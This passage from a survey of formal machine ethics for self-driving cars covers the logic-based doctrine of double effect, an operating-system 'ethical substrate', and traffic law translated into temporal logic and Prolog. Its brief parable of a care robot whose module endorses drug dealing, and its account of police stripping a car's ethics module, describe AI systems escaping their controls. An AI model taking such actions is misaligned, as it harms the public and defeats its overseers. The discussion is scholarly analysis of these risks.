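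Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain how their theorem prover, ShadowProver, searches for proofs in such a logic. It first replaces each statement about a belief or an obligation with a single unanalysed symbol, so that an ordinary first-order prover can work with the rest. If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds the results to the premises and tries again. It stops when the rules yield nothing new. The paper leaves for future work a proof that this procedure derives everything that follows from the premises and nothing else, which is a notable gap in a program meant to provide guarantees.

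### The doctrine of double effect

Under the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state in words, an action is permissible if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
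5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, and the action is unavoidable.

Part of the doctrine's appeal is that people seem to follow it. In a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, which the paper cites, a large number of participants judged a series of dilemmas, and their choices fitted the doctrine whatever their background. But people may not want machines to do the same. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, describes experiments by Malle, Scheutz and others in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for standing by while four people died. They blamed the two about equally when the robot or human acted and one person died as a side effect.

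To turn the conditions into formulas, let Γ stand for everything the system has been told about the world. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ can be proved from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it can't. For an agent *a* considering action α at moment *t* in situation σ, the condition that the action is not forbidden becomes

Γ ⊬ O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*))

or: nobody can prove that the agent ought not to do it. The published formula has another ¬ in front of the O, which would reverse the test, so that an action that is provably permitted would fail. This looks like a slip, since the accompanying text says "not forbidden", but a car running the formula as printed would have the wrong ethics. Even the corrected formula has a drawback, because it clears any harmful action that the designers forgot to forbid.

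For the balance of good and harm, a function μ gives each effect a value at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The condition is

Σ [ Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for effects *f* that α starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for effects *f* that α ends ] > γ

where the outer sum runs over every moment *y* from *t* + 1 to a chosen horizon *H*. Ending a bad effect counts as a gain, because subtracting a negative number adds to the total.

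The condition on intentions has two parts. For at least one good effect *g*, and for every bad effect *b*, at moments *y* up to the horizon:

Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*g*, *y*)) and Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*b*, *y*))

The benefit must also exceed γ without counting good effects that the agent did not intend. This prevents an agent from using an unintended benefit to justify serious harm.

The condition about means needs a new operator, ▷, read as "is a means to". For every bad effect *b* and good effect *g*:

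Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*b*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂))

To decide whether a harm is a means, the prover removes from Γ every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the remaining formulas imply that the good effect does not happen, the harm was a means to it. The paper calls this definition "far from perfect". It works less intuitively when the harm and the benefit involve the same object, because removing every formula that mentions a window, for example, also removes those about whether it breaks.

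They leave out the last condition, about what the agent would prefer and whether the action is unavoidable, because it requires reasoning about how things might have been, which is much harder to automate.

### Two trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing a third person in front of it. These cases are useful for testing the formulas because they differ only in how the third person dies, even though Bringsjord and Sen had dismissed such dilemmas a year earlier as a red herring for self-driving cars.

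Each death has a value of −1 at every moment, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. If we count a prevented death as a bad effect that the action ends, each moment after the trolley would have hit the two people contributes 2 − 1 = 1, so both actions pass this test. The prover is also given the obligation to save the two people, and it derives the intention to save them from that obligation. It approved the switch but rejected the push, because in the push case the trolley would not have stopped without the third person.

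The switch case used 39 formulas. Simulating it took 0.591 seconds without the action and 1.116 seconds with it, and checking the condition about means took another 0.49 seconds. The total was about 2.2 seconds, excluding the checks on prohibitions and intentions, which took 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. A car at 50 km/h covers about 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which is further than the 24 metres it needs to stop. The system was a research prototype, and newer computers are faster, but describing a city street takes far more than 39 formulas.

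The paper acknowledges a deeper difficulty that faster hardware cannot remove. No program can determine, for all premises and conclusions in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows. A good prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but if there is none it may search forever. This is a particular problem for the doctrine, because an action is permissible only if there is no proof that it is forbidden and no proof that the agent intends harm. If time runs out before the prover finds a proof, the car has to treat the action as either permitted or forbidden. Someone has to decide which in advance, and either choice can lead to a death.

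Checking proofs is much easier than finding them. Nallur and colleagues report that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu propose to verify an agent's conclusions by checking each step of its reasoning against the permitted rules of inference. This works when the car has proved that it must brake, but not when its permission to swerve depends on the absence of a proof, because then there are no steps to check. Engineers could avoid endless searches by limiting the logic to a fixed number of objects and moments, but they would lose some of the generality for which Bringsjord chose it.

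### A child, an empty pavement and a bystander

Suppose the child from the earlier example steps out from behind the parked van when the self-driving car is too close to stop. The pavement on the left is empty except for a litter bin. On the right, another car is driving alongside. The self-driving car could move into that car's lane and push it onto the far pavement, where a man is standing. We assign each death a value of −100, damage to a car −5 and a broken bin −1, and set γ to 10. To keep the sums short, we count each effect once rather than at every moment.

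*Is the action forbidden?* Traffic law normally forbids both driving on the pavement and ramming other cars. If the designers make both bans absolute, the car can do neither, so it brakes in a straight line and hits the child. They could instead allow driving on the pavement only when it is clear and somebody in the road is in mortal danger. But they would have to foresee that exception, and the Core Argument was about situations that nobody foresaw.

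*Does the good outweigh the harm?* Swerving left saves the child and damages our car and the bin, for a total of 100 − 5 − 1 = 94, so it passes. Shoving the other car saves the child, kills the man and damages two cars, for a total of 100 − 100 − 10 = −10, so it fails.

If the car has an obligation to spare the child, it intends to do so. Nothing in Γ implies that it intends to break the bin or hurt the man, so both manoeuvres meet the condition on intention. In most driving this condition would rule out few manoeuvres, since no manufacturer would give a car the goal of hurting anyone.

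*The harm must not be the means of saving the child.* Both manoeuvres pass this condition too. The child would still be safe without the bin, and also without the man, because our car would have left the lane anyway. The shove would fail only if saving the child depended on the man, for example if his body had to stop a runaway car before it reached the child.

So only the arithmetic rules out the shove, unless the designers have forbidden ramming. If there are two children in the road, the shove has a value of 200 − 100 − 10 = 90 and passes every formula. The car is then allowed to kill a bystander even though it could swerve onto an empty pavement for a total of 194, because the formulas test each action without comparing it with the alternatives. The omitted condition would have ruled out the shove, since killing the man is avoidable when the pavement is free. Govindarajulu and colleagues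 later wrote that a reasoner for ethics should be able to find the most ethical action, not only a permissible one.

### When the car is not sure

The example assumes that the car knows there is a child. Suppose instead that the object could be a plastic bag, and the car assigns a probability *p* to its being a child. The expected value of swerving left is then 100*p* − 6, which exceeds 10 only if *p* is above 0.16. The 2017 formulas do not include *p*, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

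Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer a partial remedy in *Strength Factors* (2017), which grades beliefs on five levels, from "acceptable" through "beyond reasonable doubt" to "certain". A conclusion takes the level of its weakest premise. These levels are easier to explain to a passenger than probabilities, but they can hide risk. Suppose a decision to swerve depends on ten independent beliefs, each 95 per cent likely to be true and all at the same level. The conclusion that all ten are true has that level too, although its probability is only about 60 per cent (0.95^10). The system also treats everything the agent perceives as certain, which is a poor assumption for a camera in fog.

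Sensors can also contradict one another. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the doctrine to a military squad that must decide whether to destroy a former hospital. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside. Radar then picks up two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, but the repaired drone's view through a window shows civilians with a car engine. The program concludes that the benefit condition fails, so the squad may not destroy the building.

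The conclusion is sensible, but the program reaches it largely by counting two reports against the attack and one for it. One of the two came from the high-altitude drone, which was wrong about the building being empty. A car that counted its sensors this way could accept the readings of two blinded cameras over those of a working radar. The paper responds to a similar worry about perception by saying that its reasoning starts only after other software has turned sensor data into formulas, and that this earlier step is outside its authors' expertise.

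### Checking a car that was not built on logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two ways to use the doctrine. Engineers can build a system on the logic from the start, or they can add a layer that checks decisions made by an existing system, which may be a neural network. The layer can work only if the system exposes two kinds of information:

- what it intends, and does not intend, at any moment
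- which actions it regards as prohibited

The layer also needs the likely effects of each action and their values, but these are not enough without the intentions. In the paper's example, two driving systems have the same values and choices. Each must hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can, so its action violates the doctrine, while the other's identical action does not.

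The difference would matter on the next trip, when the car whose goals include killing dogs meets one it could easily avoid, even though a carmaker might want the car to hit the first dog in either case. A checker that looked only at effects would detect the problem on that second trip, provided that a dead dog had a negative value.

The intention of a classical planning program is easy to identify, because the program receives an explicit goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. A system that only maximises a reward has no separate goal, so one proposal is to split its description of the world into separate variables and add goal states. The checker also cannot infer intentions from values alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know they probably won't.

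A complete black box can't be checked in this way. One could ask it to state its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on whether the answer was true. A learned driving system with separate components may expose its forecasts and its proposed path, which are enough to estimate the effects of a manoeuvre but not to show which of those effects the system intended.

### Ethics in the operating system

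A checking layer protects nobody if someone can switch it off. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) illustrates this with a parable set in 2084. A health company's robots lack the logic-based ethical controls that earlier robots had, and the company buys an empathy module for the robots that care for dying patients. One of these robots looks after a man whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. Among his belongings it finds a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The module classifies the teacher's conduct as right and directs the robot to do the same.

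Bringsjord and Sen give a version for cars. A module stops the car from combining excessive speed with reckless lane changes. A police force that wants to use the car to chase criminals has its technicians remove the module. Nothing then stops the car from driving this way when it later finds that doing so could achieve something very valuable.

The proposed solution is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the sensors and actuators below and all the decision-making software above. Every action the robot plans needs the substrate's approval, and ideally every change to the software does too. Each module comes with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a statement of its knowledge. A theorem prover combines these with the robot's own rules and knowledge and looks for a contradiction.

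In the police example, Ob(*p*) means "*p* is obligatory". The operating system contains Ob(¬(*fast* ∧ *weave*)), which forbids doing both at once. A new pursuit module contains Ob(*keep up*), which looks harmless by itself. But if the car's knowledge implies that keeping up in heavy traffic requires driving fast and weaving, the prover derives Ob(*fast* ∧ *weave*), because in standard deontic logic whatever an obligatory state requires is also obligatory. This contradicts the operating system's rule, since the same logic does not allow a thing and its opposite both to be obligatory, so the module can't run. The paper reports a test of a similar chain of reasoning, from caring for a patient's needs to selling drugs. Each module passed when checked separately, and the prover found the contradiction when it considered everything together.

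Instead of rejecting the module, the system could repair the conflict. The paper suggests looking for the smallest change that removes the contradiction, but that change might be to delete the rule against reckless driving. The designers would have to mark some rules that the system can't change, and decide who may grant exceptions, since the police sometimes have good reason to drive fast.

The check also depends on the accuracy of the lists. Under the proposal, a module may work in any way, even "by throwing darts at a wall", as long as it comes with this information. For a neural network, somebody has to write or extract the lists, and an entry such as "stay in lane" doesn't prove anything about what the network will do in fog. The substrate can still check each action when it is proposed, but then it is a runtime monitor like those described earlier, placed where it is harder to remove.

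Tampering is still possible. According to the 2015 chapter, many cars have speed limiters, and instructions for disabling them are available online. Someone with full control of a car's computer can replace its operating system, even one built on a verified kernel such as seL4. Anyone who can rewrite the moral rules can also use the same machinery to cause harm.

The substrate remained largely a proposal. In 2015 the laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. In their 2021 hospital example, Bringsjord and colleagues still describe the operating-system step as incomplete, though they say finishing it would require no new research.

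### Courteous and heroic cars

The condition that an action must not be forbidden relies on a ranking of actions. Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy includes the usual categories of forbidden, neutral and obligatory acts, but also acts that are right without being required. Some of these are merely courteous, such as wishing a shop assistant a nice day, while others are heroic, such as running into a burning building to save someone. For a self-driving car, a courteous act might be letting another driver out of a side road.

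The laboratory demonstrated heroism with toy-scale equipment. A small self-driving car is about to run over the Bert doll when a robot perched above the track dives to block the car, destroying itself. Like the earlier demonstration with two toy cars, this one shows that a machine can act on such a ranking when its designers have supplied the relevant facts. Neither demonstration tests whether a machine would recognise a chance for heroism on a real street.

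The heroic robot also violates the original doctrine of double effect if its own destruction counts as a bad effect. If we remove the robot from the scene, the car hits Bert, so the robot's destruction is a means to saving him. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a revised doctrine that solves this problem by allowing an agent to use harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. The logic must then express an agent's beliefs about itself *as* itself, which the simplified calculus in their paper cannot do.

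For cars, the exception is narrow because it applies only when the harm is confined to the car itself. An empty driverless taxi could block a runaway lorry heading for a school crossing. If the taxi has a passenger who might be bruised, however, the damage to its bodywork counts as a forbidden means, and the taxi must let the lorry pass. A designer could avoid this absurd result by giving damage to the car a value of zero, so that it is not a bad effect, but then the car would have no reason to avoid wrecking itself.

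### Who chooses the principle and supplies the facts?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu summarise their method in four steps: choose an ethical theory and a specific code, automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, build that reasoning into the operating system, and install the result in a machine. In their exchange with Louise Dennis and Vivek Nallur, two computer scientists who also work on machine ethics, they imagine a freight yard whose robots follow the doctrine of double effect. One robot sees a runaway train about to crush five others and flips a switch so that the train destroys only one. Apart from a lack of money and talent, they see no reason for governments not to require such systems from companies that transport goods and people.

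Dennis objects that perfect reasoning can start from bad information. A smart home should turn on the lights when people have to evacuate at night, but the doctrine forbids this if the home's engineers have listed the use of electricity as harmful and intended. The same problem arises whenever a car brakes hard and wears down its tyres. Someone has to decide that the wear is unintended, or that it isn't a harm worth counting, and a proof can't show that they decided correctly. Dennis also doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to intend an outcome. She recommends checking the supplied information separately, for example by using model checking to explore many versions of a scenario.

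Nallur is more concerned about how to choose an ethical theory. Several principles may apply to the same case and give different answers, and people facing concrete harms often waver between them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agree that this is a serious problem. They report that the main ethical theories contradict one another and that their solution is not yet ready to share.

They argue that it is "mathematically impossible" to automate ethics using machine learning alone, because ethical principles consist of statements. This doesn't follow, because language models also take in and produce statements, and whether they can apply them reliably has to be tested by experiment. Dennis would accept a range of designs, from systems that need rigorous ethical reasoning in every decision to systems that need only a governor, a module with transparent rules that oversees a learned system. The 2025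 agent that learns its moral reasons falls between these extremes. The trigger-and-response rules proposed in 2026 are closer to a governor, and because they refer to events and responses, they avoid the question of what the machine intends.

Despite their differences, Nallur and colleagues agree that most current systems whose decisions have ethical consequences should use formal reasoning for those decisions. They add that testing, consultation and monitoring after deployment are also essential, because it is often hard to tell which principle applies in a concrete situation.

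When principles conflict, Nallur suggests that the machine should follow the one the people affected prefer. He developed this idea for robots that care for elderly people, where a designer can ask the patient and the family how to balance privacy against safety. A car affects everyone on the street, including people it cannot ask, such as the child behind the van. For many everyday conflicts on the road, though, legislators have already written a compromise into the traffic code.

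## Traffic law written in logic and software checked against it

Some researchers want a self-driving car to reason explicitly from the traffic code instead of learning its rules from examples of human driving, and they want proof that the car's decision-making software follows those rules. Henry Prakken, a specialist in artificial intelligence and law, examined the idea in 2017 using Dutch traffic law. According to Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, he concluded that somebody has to formalise the rules, and he thought "safe and anticipatory" driving deserved more attention than trolley problems. He also recognised that formalising the rules is hard because traffic law contains vague terms, unwritten exceptions and conflicting rules. All three problems can arise in translating a single rule.

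### A stop sign in temporal logic

Rule 171 of the UK's Highway Code covers junctions with a stop sign and a solid white line across the road. The driver "MUST stop behind the line" and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic" before moving off.

To translate this we need an operator for "until". Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain that φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some time, and φ to hold until then. With G for "at every moment", a first attempt might be

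G (approaching → (¬enter U stopped))

or: whenever the car is approaching the junction, it does not enter until it has stopped. This looks right but forbids normal driving. Suppose the car stops, starts to roll and crosses the line a second later. While it rolls it is still approaching, so the formula requires it to stop again before it enters. The translator can fix this by replacing "approaching" with "arrive", which is true only at the moment when the car first comes within, say, 30 metres of the line.

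The operator U causes another problem because it requires the car to stop at the line eventually, so a car that turns into a driveway 10 metres before the line would break the rule. The weaker operator W, "weak until", lets the car never stop there as long as it never enters.

*How near is "behind the line"?* The third car in a queue may come to rest 12 metres back, which is behind the line. If that counts, the car can then follow the other two across without stopping again. So the translator adds a condition, "at line", and has to choose a distance for it. With a limit of 2 metres, a driver who stops 2.5 metres back to leave room for a pedestrian breaks the rule. "Stopped" needs a number too, since a speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero, and the translator must decide whether an instant is long enough. The formula is now

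G (arrive → (¬enter W (stopped ∧ at line)))

Waiting for a safe gap needs a second formula, G (move off → safe gap), and the translator has to define "safe gap" because Rule 171 gives no figure. Suppose our car must travel 12 metres to clear the nearest lane and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, which takes about 3.5 seconds. If the translator adds a margin of 2 seconds, the nearest car on the main road must be at least 5.5 seconds away, or about 76 metres at 50 km/h and 107 metres at 70 km/h. Other drivers might have to brake if there were no margin, while a margin of 10 seconds might keep our car at the line for the whole rush hour.

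*Which exceptions apply?* The rule doesn't mention any, but a police officer may wave the car through. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code: people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. The translator can add the officer:

G (arrive → (¬enter W ((stopped ∧ at line) ∨ waved on)))

Somebody has to think of each further exception, and adding it makes the formula longer. If a law contains a phrase such as "unless necessary", the translator must either list what counts as necessary or leave "necessary" as a symbol and have another part of the car determine when it is true.

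The translation also loses a legal distinction. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) explains that a capitalised MUST in the Highway Code refers to legislation, and a driver who disobeys commits an offence. Most other rules describe what a good driver does. Rule 171 uses MUST only for the stop, but in temporal logic both of its requirements begin with the same operator, G.

### Formalising larger parts of the code

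Much of the work on whole groups of rules concerns Germany. According to Manas and colleagues, Esterle and colleagues used temporal logic to write motorway rules from the German traffic code, such as keeping a safe distance and passing only on the left. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich drew on both German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. The group used metric temporal logic, a variant that can express deadlines, to write motorway rules on following distances and overtaking restrictions, and later added rules on right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections.

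*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's method for motorways. The researchers extract a rule from the legal text, make it concrete, define the basic terms and then build the formula. They decide what "near" and "safe" mean in the middle two steps. A program can then check automatically whether a car's trajectory satisfies every rule. Like a runtime monitor, it checks only one trajectory at a time.

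Another variant, signal temporal logic, gives the car a score for each rule. If the required gap is 40 metres, a car that keeps 45 scores +5 and one that keeps 38 scores −2. A planner can use the score to choose a comfortable margin over barely complying. Comparing violations of different rules is harder, because somebody has to decide how many metres short of the required gap are as bad as 10 km/h over the speed limit.

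In the Isabelle/HOL work mentioned earlier, Albert Rizaldi and colleagues, including Althoff, formalised not just safe distances but also the German traffic code's rules on overtaking, which they wrote in temporal logic, and verified the result. Such a proof cannot show that the formula's definition of overtaking covers the same manoeuvres as a German court's. Zin and colleagues point out that this work relied heavily on experts who wrote the formulas by hand.

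### Rules that can lose to other rules

Listing every exception inside a formula soon becomes unmanageable. Defeasible deontic logic keeps the general rule short and lets more specific rules defeat it. Suppose our car comes up behind a delivery van that has broken down in its lane, on a road with a solid white line in the middle. With O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted", an engineer might write:

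- *r1*: solid line ⇒ O ¬cross
- *r2*: lane blocked ∧ oncoming lane clear ⇒ P cross
- *r2* defeats *r1*

If the car has detected only the line, the rules imply that it must not cross. When it also detects that the van is blocking the lane and nothing is coming, that conclusion no longer follows, and the car may cross. In standard temporal logic, by contrast, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. The engineer can also add a third rule, that nobody may cross when a police officer signals them to stop, and rank it above *r2* without rewriting the other two.

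The exceptions and their ranking must come from outside the logic. If two rules conflict and neither defeats the other, neither conclusion follows, so the car needs a default behaviour, which for the car behind the van is probably to wait.

Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues used this logic to model the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Their program takes facts about the road from a structured vocabulary and determines whether a car may safely overtake. Collenette and colleagues report that Bhuiyan's team tested it on simulated overtaking scenarios and asked experts in the field to interpret what happened. Using outside experts makes the test more credible than a check by the designers alone. But a simulator supplies the program with clean facts, and the test covered only one manoeuvre under one state's law.

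### A car that asks for legal advice

Collenette and colleagues put the British rules of the road in a program, the Rules of the Road Advisor, that is separate from the software that drives the car. The car sends it a description of the situation and its intended actions, and the program returns a list of actions, each marked "must" or "should". A manufacturer could then keep its driving software secret and still let a regulator check whether the car follows the advice. The manufacturer could also replace the British rules with another country's.

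The researchers analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand. They left out some that make no sense for a machine, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts. This produced 313 rules in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules.

Rule 226, for example, requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", allows them to use fog lights as well, and requires them to switch the fog lights off when visibility improves. The advisor has one entry for the belief "visibility seriously reduced" and another for "visibility clear". An entry applies when the car has sent all the beliefs and intentions in that entry and the context, either "standard" or "emergency", matches. In the researchers' example, a car has left a foggy area with its fog lights on. The advisor replies that the car must turn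 them off, drive with care and attention, show consideration for others and not drive dangerously.

The program is fast because it only compares lists. A query about a red light, with 15 beliefs, took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. A car at 50 km/h moves less than 2 centimetres in that time. The theorem prover that checked the doctrine of double effect needed more than 2 seconds. But the advisor is fast partly because the car has to make the harder judgements. For example, the Highway Code defines seriously reduced visibility as "generally when you cannot see for more than 100 metres", and the car must determine whether that is true before it sends a query.

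To test the advisor, the researchers ran two simulated drivers on a simple grid of roads. One obeyed everything on the list. The other, called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts" and otherwise tried to finish as quickly as possible. Both obeyed traffic lights. After overtaking a slow car, the obedient driver returned to the left lane, but the morally bankrupt one did not. When turning right, which in Britain means crossing the oncoming lane, the obedient driver waited for a gap, while the other turned in front of the traffic.

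The researchers say they would fail the morally bankrupt driver, although "strictly speaking" it drives legally. But it does not drive legally by the standard of their own advisor, which lists showing consideration and driving with care as "musts". The researchers themselves say that the right turn violated both. The driver broke these rules because nothing in the program connects "be considerate" with any particular movement of the car. The obedient driver could follow the more specific "should" rules instead, which worked, but only where the Highway Code contains such a rule.

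Following the rules strictly can also look odd and worry other road users. For example, Rule 113 lets drivers switch off their headlights at night on a road with street lighting. This is partly why the researchers leave the final decision to the car. The car must also resolve any conflicts between the advisor's recommendations, because the advisor does not check for them.

### Checking the program that decides

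If the car makes the final decision, somebody needs to verify the part that makes it. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues put the high-level choices into a *rational agent*, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and leave steering and sensing to other software. A belief is a stored statement, such as "there is an obstacle to the north". A goal is a statement that the program tries to make true, and a plan specifies what to do for a given goal and set of beliefs. A model checker can read each of these separately, so it can test *why* the agent acted as well as what it did.

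In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) built such an agent for a taxi. They wrote it in Gwendolen, a language for rational agents, and verified it with the AJPF model checker. The taxi drives in four directions on a square grid with fixed obstacles. It collects passengers, records dead ends and refuses a ride if it believes an obstacle blocks the pick-up or drop-off point.

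The researchers report that they verified all the agent's plans, but they set out only one property in detail. When a crash is unavoidable, the taxi should choose the obstacle that does the least damage. In simplified form, with F for "at some moment", the first half of the property is

G ((Bel(crash unavoidable) ∧ Bel(low-damage option)) → F Goal(hit low-damage option))

Here Bel marks what the agent believes, and Goal marks what it is trying to do. The other half requires the agent to choose moderate damage when no low-damage option exists. In the published scenario, the taxi has one ride to complete and obstacles on three sides. The verifier checked 25,465 states and confirmed the property.

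So in this model the agent always makes the specified choice, given its beliefs, but that choice may not be a good one. "Damage" means physical damage to the vehicle, so if the obstacles included a concrete post and a cyclist, a taxi with this property would hit the cyclist. The paper's obstacles have only damage levels, and the work is presented as a first result that isn't concerned with real roads. Still, the example shows how a proof can be correct even when the specification it verifies is bad.

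Collenette and colleagues suggest a property closer to traffic law, that the agent never ignores a "must" from the advisor. If a model checker proved this, and the Prolog rules represented the law correctly, the agent's decisions would always comply with the rules. They did not carry out the proof. For "should", they propose a weaker property, that the agent ignores such advice only when it has a good reason. Somebody would have to define what counts as a good reason.

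### Breaking a rule for the right reason

Collenette and colleagues think ethical considerations can override nearly every rule in the Highway Code. They point to a 2016 design by Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues for an unmanned aircraft that may ignore Britain's Rules of the Air if doing so will save lives. The designers of such an agent rank the principles that a plan might violate. If every available plan violates a principle, the agent chooses the plan with the least serious violations. A model checker can verify that the agent always picks the most ethical plan available, based on the information it has. Other researchers later adapted the system to cars.

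For the car behind the broken-down van, a designer might rank the violations as follows, from worst to least bad: endangering a person, driving on the pavement, crossing a solid line and holding up traffic. Waiting only holds up traffic, so the car waits, even for an hour. If the designer ranks holding up traffic as worse than crossing the line, the car crosses as soon as the oncoming lane is clear, even if the van's driver is about to move off. A model checker can confirm that the car follows either ranking, even though both can lead to bad behaviour. To get sensible behaviour, the ranking has to take account of how long the delay lasts, which means the designer has to choose numbers again.

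### Obligations from the best available actions

The advisor and the ranked principles take obligations as given. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas instead derive them from the values a designer assigns to possible futures. They use dominance act utilitarianism, a logic from the philosopher John Horty. At any moment, many *histories* are possible, each a complete course of events with a numerical value. An action rules out some histories, but which of the remaining ones happens may depend on other drivers.

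One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other drivers do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The definition of obligation is then:

the car ought to ensure *A* if and only if every optimal action guarantees *A*

Suppose a self-driving car is trying to merge and another car is approaching. If the self-driving car yields, the outcome is worth 8 whatever the other driver does. If it pushes in, the outcome is worth 10 when the other driver brakes and −100 when he doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, because pushing in is better in the first case and worse in the second. Both are therefore optimal, and the car has no obligation to yield. This is true even if only one driver in a hundred would brake, because the logic doesn't use probabilities. But if the designer lowers the value of pushing in successfully from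 10 to 7, yielding is better in both cases and the car is obliged to yield.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker that determines which obligations a system has, rather than whether it meets them. They applied it to a published controller for joining, following and leaving a motorway. Earlier work had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses this controller. The checker confirmed that the car can join the motorway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one possible future without a collision.

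However, the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, not even at the next step, except when it had already abandoned the manoeuvre. In this logic an agent ought to ensure only what it can guarantee alone, and in the model a reckless driver can hit the car whatever the car does. But people usually think a careful driver has a duty to try to avoid a collision, even though she isn't to blame when somebody else hits her.

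The researchers then added a second car that normally avoids collisions, and gave yielding a high value. Now, at the point where the two cars might conflict, our car did have an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, the obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. In another version, making considerate driving optimal took away an ambulance's permission to leave the motorway early. An engineer who adjusts such values to make a car merge more smoothly may not notice that its obligations have changed, but the checker can reveal the change before the car is on the road.

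Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalised the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. Traffic stops if every car only gives way, so they added an obligation on the group of cars to let somebody go. They first translated "not taken" as requiring each car to ensure that either it does not proceed or everybody else gives way. But if a car is skidding across a wet junction and can't stop, it follows that the car ought to make everybody else give way, which is unreasonable.

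In their final version, a car that has not been granted the right of way does not proceed, which seems to have the same flaw. If the skidding car cannot avoid proceeding, it can satisfy the rule only by having the right of way, so it again follows in the logic that the car ought to ensure that it has the right of way. A better rule might apply only to cars that can stop. Ordinary readers supply that condition without noticing, so it is a good example of Prakken's unwritten exceptions.

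### Who decides what the words mean?

One reply to Prakken is to keep the formal rules so close to the original text that lawyers can check them. Sartor and colleagues wrote the Highway Code's rules for junctions (170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, so that people and cars could both use them. In one of their rules, a vehicle potentially violates entering the junction if it has a red light and it is not the case that the vehicle is stopped. A traffic lawyer could read that rule and object to it, but probably couldn't do the same with a formula in metric temporal logic.

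Readable rules make vagueness easier to see but don't remove it. The authors acknowledge that people know how to deal with phrases such as "take extra care", while a machine may need additional rules to represent this common sense. They also assume that the car's sensor readings are correct.

Their treatment of exceptions is more original. A simulated roadside monitor, standing in for a camera or the police, records only a *potential* violation. A separate program, the validator, then checks for a legal excuse. When a car and an ambulance both pass a red light, the monitor reports both, but the validator clears the ambulance. Human law works in roughly the same way, since courts consider many excuses only after the event. But the car still has to decide what to do beforehand, and the validator recognises only the excuses in its rules. Excusing a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency,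 which is one of their own examples, would require another rule.

The usual way to handle conflicts between rules is to rank them, either pair by pair, as in defeasible logic, or in a full hierarchy called a rulebook. Ranking works well when lawmakers have already set the order, as when a police officer's signals override a traffic light. When they haven't, an engineer has to choose the order, a decision that normally belongs to a legislature or a court.

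### Translation by language model

Translating hundreds of traffic rules into logic by hand is slow, and traffic codes change, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. TR2MTL prompts a language model to reason step by step as it translates German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. Its accuracy with GPT-4 was 72.91 per cent, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Manas and Paschke (2025), in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, say that TR2MTL reduces the work of specifying rules by hand, but they list delays and invented content among the general weaknesses of methods based on language models.

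Zin and colleagues chose harder material. They took 20 rules about the solid white line road marking from German court decisions and kept the ambiguous legal wording. Their prompt leads the model through four stages. The model first identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule is a duty, a ban or a permission. Next, it describes the scene, adding facts the rule leaves out, such as that a solid line separates two directions of traffic. It then writes the rule in Prolog with a short explanation, and finally puts everything into a standard format for review.

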